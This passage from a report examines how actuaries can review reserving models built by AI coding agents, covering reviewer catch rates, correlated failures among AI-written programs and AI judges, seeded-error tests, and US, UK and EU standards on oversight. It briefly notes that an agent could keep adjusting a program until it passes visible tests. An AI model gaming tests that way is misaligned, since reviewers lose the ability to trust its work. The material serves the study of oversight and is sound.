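This can be the right choice even if it lets more errors through in total. Say 20 of the 100 changes affect the reserve and 80 affect only internal reports. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in both groups lets 0.8 errors into the reserve and 3.2 into the reports. If the reviewer moves time to the reserve and the catch rates become 80% and 40%, 0.4 errors get into the reserve and 4.8 into the reports. The total rises from 4 to 5.2, but the number in the reserve halves. However, someone has to judge the risk before knowing where the errors are. Deloitte's staff in Australia presumably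 thought formatting citations was a low-risk use of AI.

His second idea is to have AI build reusable components instead of a new Python program for every task. The firm tests each component thoroughly and then reuses it within set limits. For instance, a chain ladder component might be approved only for triangles with no missing cells. Durkin points out that each use, and any change, still needs a check. In an invented example, reviewing 30 new models at three days each takes 90 days, while spending ten days on one shared component and half a day on each of its 30 uses takes 25 days. However, any error missed in the component's review gets into all 30 models, so that review should not be shortened to save time.

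AI could also support single judgements. Durkin's example is a reserving system that flags an unusual development pattern, offers alternative assumptions and shows the effect of each. In the invented claims triangle from earlier, claims for 2024 grew by 40% in their second year, compared with 50% for 2022 and 60% for 2023. An actuary can consider in an afternoon whether to expect 40% for 2025 as well, instead of the average of 49.7%. Doing so would reduce the reserve for that year from £1,152,000 to £993,000.

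But a list of options can leave out the right one. Growth in 2024 may have been low only because the claims department fell behind with payments, in which case neither figure would be suitable. Durkin says actuaries must be free to challenge the options, not just choose between them. Someone also has to have checked the program that calculates the effects.

Finally, Durkin recommends checking the reviewers, perhaps with test cases that contain known errors, because people may question AI less after a long run of plausible results. He adds that reviewers need the time and authority to disagree, and enough detail to see the important issues but not so much that it hides them. These proposals are sensible, but the article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of any of them.

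### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

The drop from 4 escaped errors to 1.6 depends on the second reviewer working independently of the first, but reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as Panko's groups of three did.

Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of five easy errors and a 30% chance of finding each of the other five. Each reviewer still catches 60% on average. Both miss an easy error 1% of the time and a hard one 49% of the time, so about 2.5 errors escape. A third reviewer of the same kind would leave 1.7, compared with 0.6 if all errors were equally hard to find. The reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors even if they never speak to each other. If they trained together, or if one reads the other's notes first, the errors they miss will probably overlap more.

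A firm can reduce the overlap by giving reviewers different jobs. One might trace the data back to the accounts while the other recalculates the reserve.

Language models have the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million more cases.

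Of the 48 programs, 21 failed on at least one input. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the agents' code used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Another shared fault came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

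Taking the majority answer from three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the shared ones. However, the experiment used only one specification, and a reserve is harder to vote on than a yes-or-no decision.

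A broader test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar result. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

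Using AI to judge AI has the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% expected by chance. When used as judges, the models accepted wrong answers that matched their own. More accurate models had more errors in common, so better models may not solve the problem, although all of those tested date from 2025 or earlier. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes.

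Averaging several AI estimates doesn't remove an error they share either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small language models estimated unknown quantities and tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction. Those quantities were not reserves, and larger models may do better. Still, five assistants that all put a reserve at about £1.4 million provide much weaker evidence than five independent opinions would. A language model from another company is probably a better second reviewer than the one that wrote the code, but a firm shouldn't treat it as independent in the formula.

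### A review of one reserving model

Suppose an agent has written a new Python program for the invented triangle. The program leaves out the last development factor, so it gives a reserve of £1,371,000 instead of the correct £1,694,000, and the reviewer doesn't know this.

The review really begins before the agent writes any code, with a written specification. For a reserving model, it should state at least:

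- which payments to include, and whether they are before or after reinsurance
- the date of the valuation
- how to average the development factors, and what to assume after the last age
- whether to convert future payments into today's money, and at which rates
- which years to leave out or adjust, and why
- that the program must show results for each accident year as well as the total

A good way to check the specification is to ask a colleague to use it to work out one accident year by hand. If the colleague has to ask a question, the agent would have had to guess. This check is worth an hour because misread instructions were the most common cause of failure in Poeltl and colleagues' spreadsheet test.

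Next, the actuary runs known-answer tests, ideally written before anyone has seen the code. Some should stay hidden from the agent so that it can't keep adjusting the program until it passes. A small triangle that the actuary has worked out by hand, in which claims still grow at the last age, would expose the missing factor. Other tests need no worked answer. If every payment doubles, the reserve should double, and if claims never grow after the first year, the reserve should be zero. A blank cell in the middle of the triangle should produce a warning.

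An actuary will usually learn more from testing a model on ten awkward cases than on hundreds of ordinary ones. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed the same 200 random cases, but a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests.

If the program fails a test, it goes back before anyone reads the code. If it passes, the actuary reconciles the result to last year's. Last year's reserve minus what the insurer has paid since then is the amount that should be left if the expected final cost hasn't changed. The table shows this calculation in thousands of pounds, assuming that last year's actuary also used 1.050 for the last factor.

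| Accident year | Last year's reserve | Paid since | Should be left | Correct reserve | Faulty reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2023 | 457.6 | 352.0 | 105.6 | 105.6 | 0.0 |
| 2024 | 1,147.2 | 480.0 | 667.2 | 436.8 | 336.0 |
| Total | 1,694.8 | 922.0 | 772.8 | 542.4 | 336.0 |

The correct reserve for 2024 is £230,000 lower than the amount expected to be left, because claims for that year grew by 40% in their second year rather than the 55% last year's actuary expected. The faulty program also removes £106,000 from 2023, even though payments for that year matched the forecast exactly. Nothing that happened during the year explains that reduction, so the reviewer should look for a mistake.

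A reviewer who compared only the totals could easily miss the error. With the new accident year included, the faulty program shows a fall from £1,695,000 to £1,371,000. Claims for 2024 were lower than expected, which seems enough to explain the fall.

The fourth step is an independent calculation. Someone who hasn't read the agent's code estimates the reserve again from the original claims records rather than from data the agent has cleaned. For a small triangle, filling in the empty cells in a spreadsheet is enough. For a large one, the reviewer might recalculate two or three accident years in full and estimate the rest roughly, for example by multiplying each year's premiums by the usual ratio of claims to premiums. Repeating the agent's method tests the code, while using a different method also tests whether the agent's method was suitable.

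Before comparing the recalculation with the first program's results, the actuary should decide how large a difference needs an explanation, because it is tempting to explain away any difference once it appears. If a second AI assistant does the recalculation, it should get the specification but not the first program. A person should still work out at least one year by hand, in case both assistants misread the specification in the same way.

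By this point the reviewer should have found the missing factor, but a program without errors can still give a poor reserve, so the reviewer also challenges the assumptions. The last factor, 1.050, rests on a single accident year, 2022. If the right figure were 1.080, the reserve would be £1,888,000, or 11% higher. The reviewer might ask what older years or similar business show, and whether payments really stop at age 4. The claims department will have to supply some of the answers, since neither the agent nor the triangle has them.

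The last step is to record who checked what. In the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Dave Dillon recommends that firms set out what reviewers must check, who does it and how they record it. He also recommends "stop rules" for when a problem should trigger more review or a return to an earlier version. For an AI-built model, the record should identify the exact version of the code and of the language model, because changing the prompt or model can change the output. It should also list what nobody checked. Otherwise a later reader may take "reviewed" to mean that someone recalculated the whole reserve, when a colleague only skimmed the summary page.

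No published trial appears to have measured how many errors this sequence catches in an AI-built reserving model. But because the steps check for different things, they should be less likely to miss the same error than two people reading the same formulas.

### Measuring the catch rate

A firm can estimate its own catch rate by planting errors in a copy of an actuarial model before review, as in the spreadsheet experiments. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%.

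Twenty errors are too few for a precise answer. The 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. In the example with ten errors in 100 changes, between 2.2 and 6.1 of them would escape. If the firm repeated the exercise over several quarters and reviewers found 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%. Both intervals assume that the errors are about equally hard to find, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

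The same exercise gives a rough estimate of how many real errors are left. If the reviewers who found 12 of the 20 seeded errors also found six real ones, the model probably had about ten real errors (6 ÷ 0.6), of which about four remain. The estimate will be too low if the real errors are harder to find than the seeded ones.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) is a careful example of such a test, although the reviewers were AI and they reviewed research papers. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers, confirmed that a reader could detect each one, and left the contradicting evidence in the paper. An error counted as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong.

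The two language models, both fairly old, found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check figures and claims. Without those instructions, neither found any case where the direction of a trend had changed, though one caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims. Current models may do much better. But an average catch rate can hide a type of error that a model never catches, so a firm should calculate the rate separately for each type.

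The errors a firm plants to test its reviewers should resemble those that AI assistants make. A test that contains only broken formulas won't show whether reviewers notice a misread instruction or an outdated rule. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not which models contain planted errors, because they would probably look harder at those. The firm should also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by flagging everything.

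### Estimating what two reviewers missed

There is also a way to estimate the remaining errors without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of two-thirds. If the second reviewer's ten errors are two-thirds of the total, there are 15:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

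Together the two found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one is left.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use in software inspection back to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 review sessions but could not know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later used documents with 15 to 29 known defects, so they could check the estimates.

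The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Neither is usually true. Suppose there are 20 errors, half easy and half hard, with the same 90% and 30% chances of being found as before. On average, each reviewer finds 12 errors, and nine of these are found by both. The formula gives 12 × 12 ÷ 9 = 16. The reviewers have found 15 different errors between them, so the formula suggests that one is left when there are really five.

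*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, likewise reports that software inspections don't fully meet the assumptions and that the method underestimates the remaining faults. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find. Its simplest form for two reviewers is the number of different errors found plus half of those that only one person found. In the example with 20 errors, that gives 18, which is closer than 16. For the reviewers who found 12 and 10, it gives 14 + 3 = 17, so three errors would be left instead of one.

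The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers concentrate on different parts of the model, which makes the overlap between their findings small, or if they describe the same error so differently that nobody realises it is the same one. A firm that gives its reviewers different jobs so that they catch more errors therefore can't use this overlap to estimate how many errors remain.

Two reviewers are too few for a reliable estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four, which few actuarial teams could spare for one model. If the reviewers find no defects in common, the basic formula divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes such a case, in which a reviewer found 12 defects and the AI that built the work found none of them. A corrected formula gives a total of 12, but it always returns one reviewer's count when the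 other finds nothing, so it provides no evidence about the remaining errors.

For most firms, then, seeded errors are the better measure. The overlap between two reviewers' findings is still useful as a warning. If each finds ten errors and only two are the same, the model almost certainly needs another review.

### Which tasks to give to AI

A firm can also reduce the burden of review by limiting what it asks AI to do. Shane Leib divides actuarial work into three zones. In the Autopilot zone, people use AI freely for low-risk, structured tasks, such as summarising meeting notes or setting up basic tests. In the Co-pilot zone, AI helps with tasks such as prototyping calculations or suggesting unusual cases to test, and a person reviews the output closely. In the Navigator zone, which includes setting assumptions, AI only cross-checks people's work. Leib would place a task by asking how easy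 it is to validate, how far the damage from an error would spread, and how much professional judgement it needs.

The zones are easy to explain to a team, but some tasks are riskier than they look. Setting up tests is in the Autopilot zone, yet if the test code reports a failed check as passed, every later review that relies on it will miss the same errors. Work also moves between zones. For example, a model that an actuary reviewed as a prototype may end up producing the quarterly reserve. An agent that builds a whole reserve study chooses assumptions, writes calculations and formats tables in a single run, so the firm would have to divide the job before applying the zones. Leib argues for the scheme from the nature of actuarial work but does not test it.

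Ingram and Yeung (2026), in *Control, Collaboration, Augmentation*, start instead from how an actuary supervises a trainee. In the Control mode, the actuary gives the AI one step at a time and checks the result before moving on. In Collaboration, the actuary and the AI each do the steps they are better at, and the actuary keeps those that need judgement. In Augmentation, the actuary does the work and the AI comments on it like a mentor, for example by arguing against a conclusion. Ingram and Yeung also describe a Direction mode, in which the actuary defines the process before the AI starts, instead of asking afterwards how it worked.

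Checking every step, as in Control, makes errors easier to find, because each check covers little and a mistake can't spread to later steps. A reviewer who sees only the end result has to work out which step went wrong. But the checks take up much of the time that an agent saves. Collaboration depends on knowing which steps AI does well, and these change with each new language model. In Augmentation, the actuary may adopt a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. Direction makes the work easier to audit, but an agent that faithfully follows a flawed process will still get the wrong answer.

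Ingram and Yeung also note that an AI may not retain corrections from one day to the next, depending on how the firm has set it up. A reviewer who finds a misunderstanding should therefore correct the written specification as well as the code. No published trial appears to have compared these modes on actuarial work. The nearest evidence is Nikitin and Sanchez's single pension task, where accepting a few lines at a time was faster.

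Yulia Nechay and Ben Zickel propose a narrower role for AI in the same May bulletin as Leib. The actuaries set the reserve in their usual way, and a machine-learning model produces a second estimate from the same data. The model is a statistical forecasting tool, not a chat assistant, and has separate parts for things actuaries already consider, such as how claims develop and how inflation affects them. If the two results are close, Nechay and Zickel say, the actuary can have more confidence and perhaps spend less time on review. If they are far apart, the actuary looks for the reason, which might be a data problem or a hidden assumption.

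Under this arrangement, people produce their own figure, so they don't have to find every error in a finished AI model. Its main weakness is that both methods use the same data. If the insurer fell behind with payments late in 2025, the delay could look like an improvement in claims and make both reserve estimates too low. Reducing review because the figures agree would then be a mistake. A disagreement is also hard to interpret because, as Nechay and Zickel acknowledge, two competent actuaries can reach materially different results from the same portfolio.

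Nechay is the chief actuary and Zickel the chief technology officer of PredicTri, which sells machine-learning software for reserving. Their article gives no test results, but it describes a suitable test, which involves hiding the most recent payments, forecasting them and comparing the forecast with what happened. In the invented triangle, a chain ladder forecast at the end of 2024 would have predicted payments of £1,105,000 in 2025 on the existing accident years, and the insurer paid £922,000. One year of one triangle proves little, but an insurer with twenty triangles and ten years of history could test its actuaries' forecasts and the vendor's in the same way before it shortened any review.

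## What do professional standards and regulators require of the actuary who signs?

A reserve opinion is a formal statement on whether an insurer's reserve is reasonable. The actuary who signs one has much the same duties whether an agent, a colleague or the actuary wrote the code. The United States has no actuarial standard specifically for AI, and Hulme's *Professionalism in the Age of AI* describes how the existing standards apply.

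Those standards cover the actuary's own work, whatever tools it involves. Other rules cover AI systems that an insurer uses to make decisions about customers, such as whom to insure and what to charge. If an assistant only writes the code of a reserving program, the standards for actuaries apply in full, but most of the customer rules do not, because the program estimates a total for the insurer and isn't used to make decisions about individual customers. A chain ladder program also isn't an AI system, even if an AI wrote it, because it only does fixed arithmetic.

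### What the US standards require

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* covers the design, use and review of actuarial models on which someone will materially rely. It took effect in October 2020, before ChatGPT was released. An actuary who gives an opinion based on an actuarial model should understand the model's basic operations, what its results depend on most, and its known weaknesses, and should test it enough to ensure that it reasonably represents what it is meant to. An actuary who departs materially from this guidance must disclose the departure.

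ASOP 56 lists tests the actuary may use, such as checking formulas, changing key assumptions to see whether the results move as expected, and comparing the results with those of an earlier run or another model. The actuary decides which tests are sufficient. Review by a second person is optional, since the actuary "may consider" it depending on the model's nature and complexity. An insurer that wants a colleague to review every AI-built model therefore needs its own rule.

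The duty to disclose reliance on others also applies only when someone else, such as a vendor or colleague, developed the model and the actuary has limited ability to find out how it works. In that case the actuary should disclose the extent of the reliance and make a reasonable attempt to understand the model's basic workings. But an actuary can read every line of an agent's Python program, which is rarely possible with a vendor's software. If the actuary understands the program, this rule doesn't clearly require the report to mention the agent.

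Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23* (2016), the actuary should normally review data for questionable or inconsistent values. The standard does not require an audit, which is a systematic test of accuracy and completeness. The actuary may rely on data from others, who are responsible for its accuracy, but should disclose that reliance.

This works well when a claims department sends over a file, but less well when an agent then cleans it. The agent is working for the actuary, so its changes are best treated as the actuary's own, and the actuary should disclose any significant ones. Suppose the agent deletes claims with no accident date, including £50,000 of payments that belong to 2025 in the invented triangle. The reserve for that year would be about £44,000 too low. The actuary would not find the error by reviewing the cleaned file, because the deleted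 records are no longer in it. Finding it would require comparing the cleaned file's total with the original file or the accounts.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010) covers reports and other communications. A report should describe the methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for another actuary in the same field to judge whether the work is reasonable. The actuary who issues the report is responsible for each material assumption and method unless the report names someone else. If an AI agent picks a last development factor without asking, the actuary is therefore responsible for that choice, even if they didn't notice it.

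Joyce Hwu, an actuary quoted by Hulme, asks whether AI now counts as another "party". ASOP 41 lets an actuary disclaim responsibility for an assumption chosen by another party, for instance if judging it would take substantial work beyond the assignment. If an AI agent counted as a party, an actuary might try to disclaim an assumption that no person had considered.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024) holds actuaries responsible for all the services they provide, including the decision to rely on AI, and rejects "that's what the model told me" as a defence. It also treats generative AI as a model under ASOP 56, though it sets aside minor uses that duplicate tools such as co-pilots and spreadsheets. Accepting a few suggested lines of code may be a minor use, but having an agent write a whole reserving program surely isn't.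 In either case, the finished program is an actuarial model that the actuary has to understand and test.

The paper's practical advice includes these points:

- Consider whether to check the generated code, its results or both.
- Keep the prompts and the AI's responses.
- Ask whether an AI that checks another AI's work could have the same blind spots.
- Don't use AI to fill a critical gap in skill or knowledge, since an actuary who isn't qualified to do the work without AI probably isn't qualified to do it with AI.

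None of this is binding. The paper also describes uses of AI as of mid-2024, before agents could build a reserve study on their own. It allows the actuary to check either the code or the results, which now looks too lenient for a reserve. A correct result on this quarter's triangle doesn't show that the code will handle next quarter's, and someone who reads only the code may miss an error in the data.

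The standards are changing slowly. The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists work on more than a dozen standards, none devoted to AI. The most relevant project is the revision of ASOP 41. The second draft, the board's *Actuarial Communications* (2024), expanded the guidance on relying on others. A third draft followed in March 2026, with comments due by 1 June, according to the board's *ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41*. The 2010 version applies until a new one takes effect. The board has also approved a proposal to revise ASOP 43, which covers estimates of unpaid property and casualty claims and would be a natural place to address AI-built reserving models.

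### UK and international guidance

Every member of the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries must apply a standard called TAS 100 to technical actuarial work within its geographic scope, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *General Technical Actuarial Standards (TAS 100) and Technical Actuarial Guidance (TAG)*. The council, which sets technical standards for UK actuaries, issued the current version in 2023. The standard's fifth principle requires actuaries to understand the models they use, including their limitations, and to ensure that the models are fit for purpose, with sufficient controls and testing and an appropriate level of governance.

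The Financial Reporting Council's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) explains how to apply this principle to AI. The guidance is "persuasive not prescriptive", so an actuary can comply with TAS 100 in another way. It applies the principle to open-source code and makes the actuary who uses the code responsible for compliance. Code from an agent is similar because it also has no supplier to vouch for it.

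Under the guidance, an actuary can understand a model by reading its code and parameters or, if the model is too complex for that, by using other techniques to explain its results. If the model's AI techniques rule out both approaches, the actuary may be unable to comply and may need to reconsider whether the model is fit for purpose.

That warning is serious for an insurer whose AI system produces the reserve itself, since nobody can fully trace how a large language model reaches a number. It matters much less when the model writes a short program that produces the reserve, because the actuary can read the program and doesn't need to know why the model chose each line. Having an agent write code is therefore easier to reconcile with the standards than asking a chatbot for the answer, even if both give the same figure.

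The effort can also vary with what is at stake. The Financial Reporting Council's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2025) covers proportionality, and the 2024 guidance suggests full documentation for a material model behind published figures but much less for a simple model used for local decisions.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries adds rules on conduct. Its *Regulatory response to data science review* refers to the institute's general code and to APS X2, a standard that requires members to consider how far someone else should review their work. *From Bias to Black Boxes* (2024), published on the institute's behalf, discusses risks such as poor explainability and a lack of skills, but it is meant to inform discussion and does not replace any standard.

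The International Actuarial Association (IAA) has published an AI governance framework with principles for managing risks in data, modelling and outcomes. *IAA Papers to Support Responsible AI in Actuarial Practice* describes the framework as foundational guidance to raise awareness of risks. An actuary can use it to design a firm's controls, but the binding duties come from national standards.

### Signing an opinion on code that an agent wrote

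Suppose an actuary has to sign an opinion based on the agent's faulty program from earlier, which leaves out the last development factor and gives a reserve of £1,371,000 instead of £1,694,000.

The actuary has to understand how the program turns the triangle into a reserve and which assumptions matter most, such as the last factor. An actuary who can't explain why the program's reserve for 2023 is zero doesn't understand the program well enough to sign.

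One of the tests in ASOP 56 would expose the fault in minutes. If the actuary raises the last factor from 1.050 to 1.080, a correct program increases the reserve by £194,000, to £1,888,000. The faulty program still gives £1,371,000 because it never uses the factor.

An actuary could also run two of the listed tests and still miss the fault. Changing the first factor instead would move the reserve in the expected direction, though by slightly too little. Reconciling only the total with last year's could also miss the fault. Meeting the duty to do "sufficient" testing therefore depends heavily on whether the actuary knows which tests could reveal a fault.

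The US standard is fairly weak, since the actuary "should consider" preparing and keeping documentation. Any documentation the actuary does prepare should allow another actuary qualified in the same area to assess the work. The UK rules are firmer, as TAS 100 requires actuaries to document judgements, data, assumptions, limitations, controls and testing, according to the Financial Reporting Council.

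In this case, the file should contain the specification, the exact code, the data before and after cleaning, and every test with its result, including the failed tests, which show that the testing could detect problems. The prompts help show what the actuary asked for, but the code matters more because running it again on the same data will give the same reserve. If the agent writes a new program each quarter, the actuary has to repeat the tests each quarter.

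The report then has to disclose the methods, assumptions and data, along with material limitations such as the thin evidence for the last factor. It is less clear whether the report should also name the AI agent. The American Academy of Actuaries suggests that actuaries "may wish to" disclose how they used AI, for example to search, summarise documents or develop a model's inputs.

Disclosing the use of AI seems wise even where no rule requires it. Deloitte's client in Australia complained about both the errors and the company's failure to disclose its use of AI. Dave Dillon writes in the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute that he expects clients and regulators to start asking routinely whether work involved AI, what data went into it, how the actuary validated the output and what human review took place. An actuary who has kept good records can answer all four questions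 quickly.

The actuary should also read any AI-drafted wording closely. Michelle Iarkowski, who sits on a committee of the Actuarial Standards Board, warns in Hulme's article that an AI tool may treat "significant" and "material" as having many synonyms, although both have specific meanings in actuarial disclosures. If the tool rewords a sentence, it could change what the actuary is certifying.

The web version of the UK guidance on models carries a warning that an AI tool converted the page from a PDF, that nobody has verified the result, and that readers should use the original as the official version. An actuary who attached a similar warning to a reserve opinion would not meet the duty to test, because readers would have no verified original to consult.

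### Rules for insurers' AI systems

In the United States, the states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In its 2023 model bulletin, which each state can adopt, the NAIC expects insurers to have a written programme for governing AI systems that make or support decisions affecting consumers. According to a note in Hulme's article, the bulletin addresses governance, risk management and controls, and reliance on outside models and data.

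The NAIC has also been developing a tool to help state regulators find out how insurers use AI, and planned to pilot it in several states in 2026, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*. The tool covers financial risks as well as the treatment of customers, so a regulator could use it to ask about AI in reserving even when no customer decision is involved.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It advises national supervisors on applying existing insurance law to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. Under the opinion, insurers should take measures in proportion to the risk, including data governance, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. The opinion is more likely than the AI Act's high-risk rules to matter for a reserving assistant, because it isn't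 limited to decisions about individual customers.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which in insurance are those that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health cover. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not apply to the chain ladder program, but it could apply to a machine-learning program that sets individual life insurance premiums, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

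The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for this group of systems.

The most detailed list of controls is voluntary. In February 2026 the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, published the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework with more than 100 financial institutions and the US Treasury. Vajira Manathunga describes its 230 control objectives in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute:

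| Function | Objectives | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 81 | Set policies, accountability, training and controls on suppliers |
| Map | 47 | Record what each AI system is for, its limits and whom it could affect |
| Measure | 59 | Test qualities such as reliability, security and fairness |
| Manage | 43 | Decide whether to use a system, then monitor it and respond to problems |

Manathunga compares these functions with the usual actuarial cycle of defining a problem, designing a solution and monitoring the results. The comparison is fair, but an actuary who signs an opinion can't rely on the insurer's framework alone. An insurer may test a coding agent carefully and approve it for general use, but the agent can still drop a factor from one program, so the approval is little evidence that a particular program is correct.

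### Does requiring human oversight make AI safer?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. He wrote that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, but the promise of oversight can make a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, and it shifts responsibility from those who chose the algorithm to the person overseeing it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before a public process decides whether to approve it.

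Green was writing about government decisions, where there is often no agreed right answer to check against. An actuary can test a reserving program on cases with known answers, and later payments show how good the estimate was. The actuary can also refuse to sign. The first part of the argument is therefore weaker for reserving, but it still partly applies, because people caught few of the errors in spreadsheet experiments.

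The concern about legitimacy seems to apply more directly here. A manager might justify tripling the number of AI-built models by telling the board that a qualified actuary reviews each one. If the actuary has no more time than before, that assurance becomes less reliable with each added model, even though it sounds the same to the board. When an error gets through, the actuary who signed will have to answer for it, even if someone else set the workload.

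In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues for improving oversight instead of giving up on it. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions designed on that assumption. For example, overseers would have to justify their decisions and would serve for limited periods. An insurer could similarly rotate reviewers and have them record their reasons for accepting a reserve.

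Leaders of the US profession, by contrast, say that the actuary's personal responsibility still works. Laura Hanson, who chairs the Actuarial Standards Board, tells Hulme that the standards continue to require the same level of professionalism. A signature gives the public someone to hold to account, but it doesn't show how many errors the actuary finds. Darrell Knapp, a former chair of the board, warns in the article that emerging technologies may make it much easier for an actuary who takes shortcuts "to really mess up".

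Green's demand for evidence is the hardest for the current rules to meet. Neither the three US standards nor the fifth principle of TAS 100 requires a firm to measure how many errors its reviewers find. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Manathunga's account of the 230 control objectives describes measurements of AI systems but not of reviewers' performance.

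Two pieces of non-binding guidance come closer. The American Academy of Actuaries recommends critically reviewing how effective the validation programme itself is, but gives no method. The Financial Reporting Council suggests several possible measures of model risk, including the number of recorded incidents, such as coding errors found after a model went into use.

That count is useful, but it can make review look more reliable than it is. Suppose reviewers found 18 errors before sign-off and users later found two more. The catch rate appears to be 90%, but that is the most it could be, because some errors may still be undiscovered. If there are ten of these, the true rate is 60%. A firm whose users rarely check anything would record few incidents and appear to have excellent reviewers. Planting known errors avoids this problem, but none of these standards requires it.

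Better rules would also need better measurements. In the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Dale Hall summarises a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on monitoring AI systems in use. The report found no standard methods or metrics, and particularly large gaps in knowledge of how people interact with these systems and how their behaviour changes over time.

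## Do experienced professionals lose skill when they rely on AI?

A firm that measures its reviewers' catch rate this year can't assume it will be the same in five years. If AI assistants build most of the actuarial models in the meantime, the reviewers will get much less practice at building models and may lose skills they need for review. Losing a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling.

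The best-known account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), describes industrial plant operators who watch an automatic control system and take over when something goes wrong. Automation gives them less practice, so their skills fade, and a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time they are needed. But operators take over only when the plant is behaving unusually, and controlling it then takes more skill than on a normal day.

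Bainbridge applied this to knowledge as well as manual control. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first automated plants could rely on staff who had once done the work by hand, but later staff would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

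An actuary who reviews an agent's reserve studies is in a similar position. The agent handles the ordinary triangles and leaves the actuary with distorted years, new products and results that look wrong. However, an actuary usually has days to respond, while a plant operator may have minutes. An actuary can also look up a forgotten method, as long as they know that a relevant method exists.

### Lost skill or less effort?

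Performance can also drop because people stop trying as hard. A reviewer may still be able to find a missing development factor but not look for it, because the assistant is usually right. More time or better incentives might solve that problem, but rebuilding a lost skill takes practice. Several kinds of evidence could help to tell the two apart:

| Evidence | If people make less effort | If people have lost skill |
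|---|---|---|
| When performance drops | Soon after the tool arrives | Gradually, as practice is missed |
| Work without the tool, with a reward for accuracy | Performance recovers quickly | Performance stays low until people practise |
| Time spent checking | Probably falls | May stay the same or rise |
| Questions about how the calculation works | People can still answer them | People struggle to answer them |

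The most convincing study would test how well people work without the tool, both before they start using it and much later, and compare them with similar people who never used it. None of the studies below does all of this.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

The closest professional case is an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly accountants and managers at the firm, between 2016 and 2020. They set out to study automation in general and discovered the loss of skill by chance.

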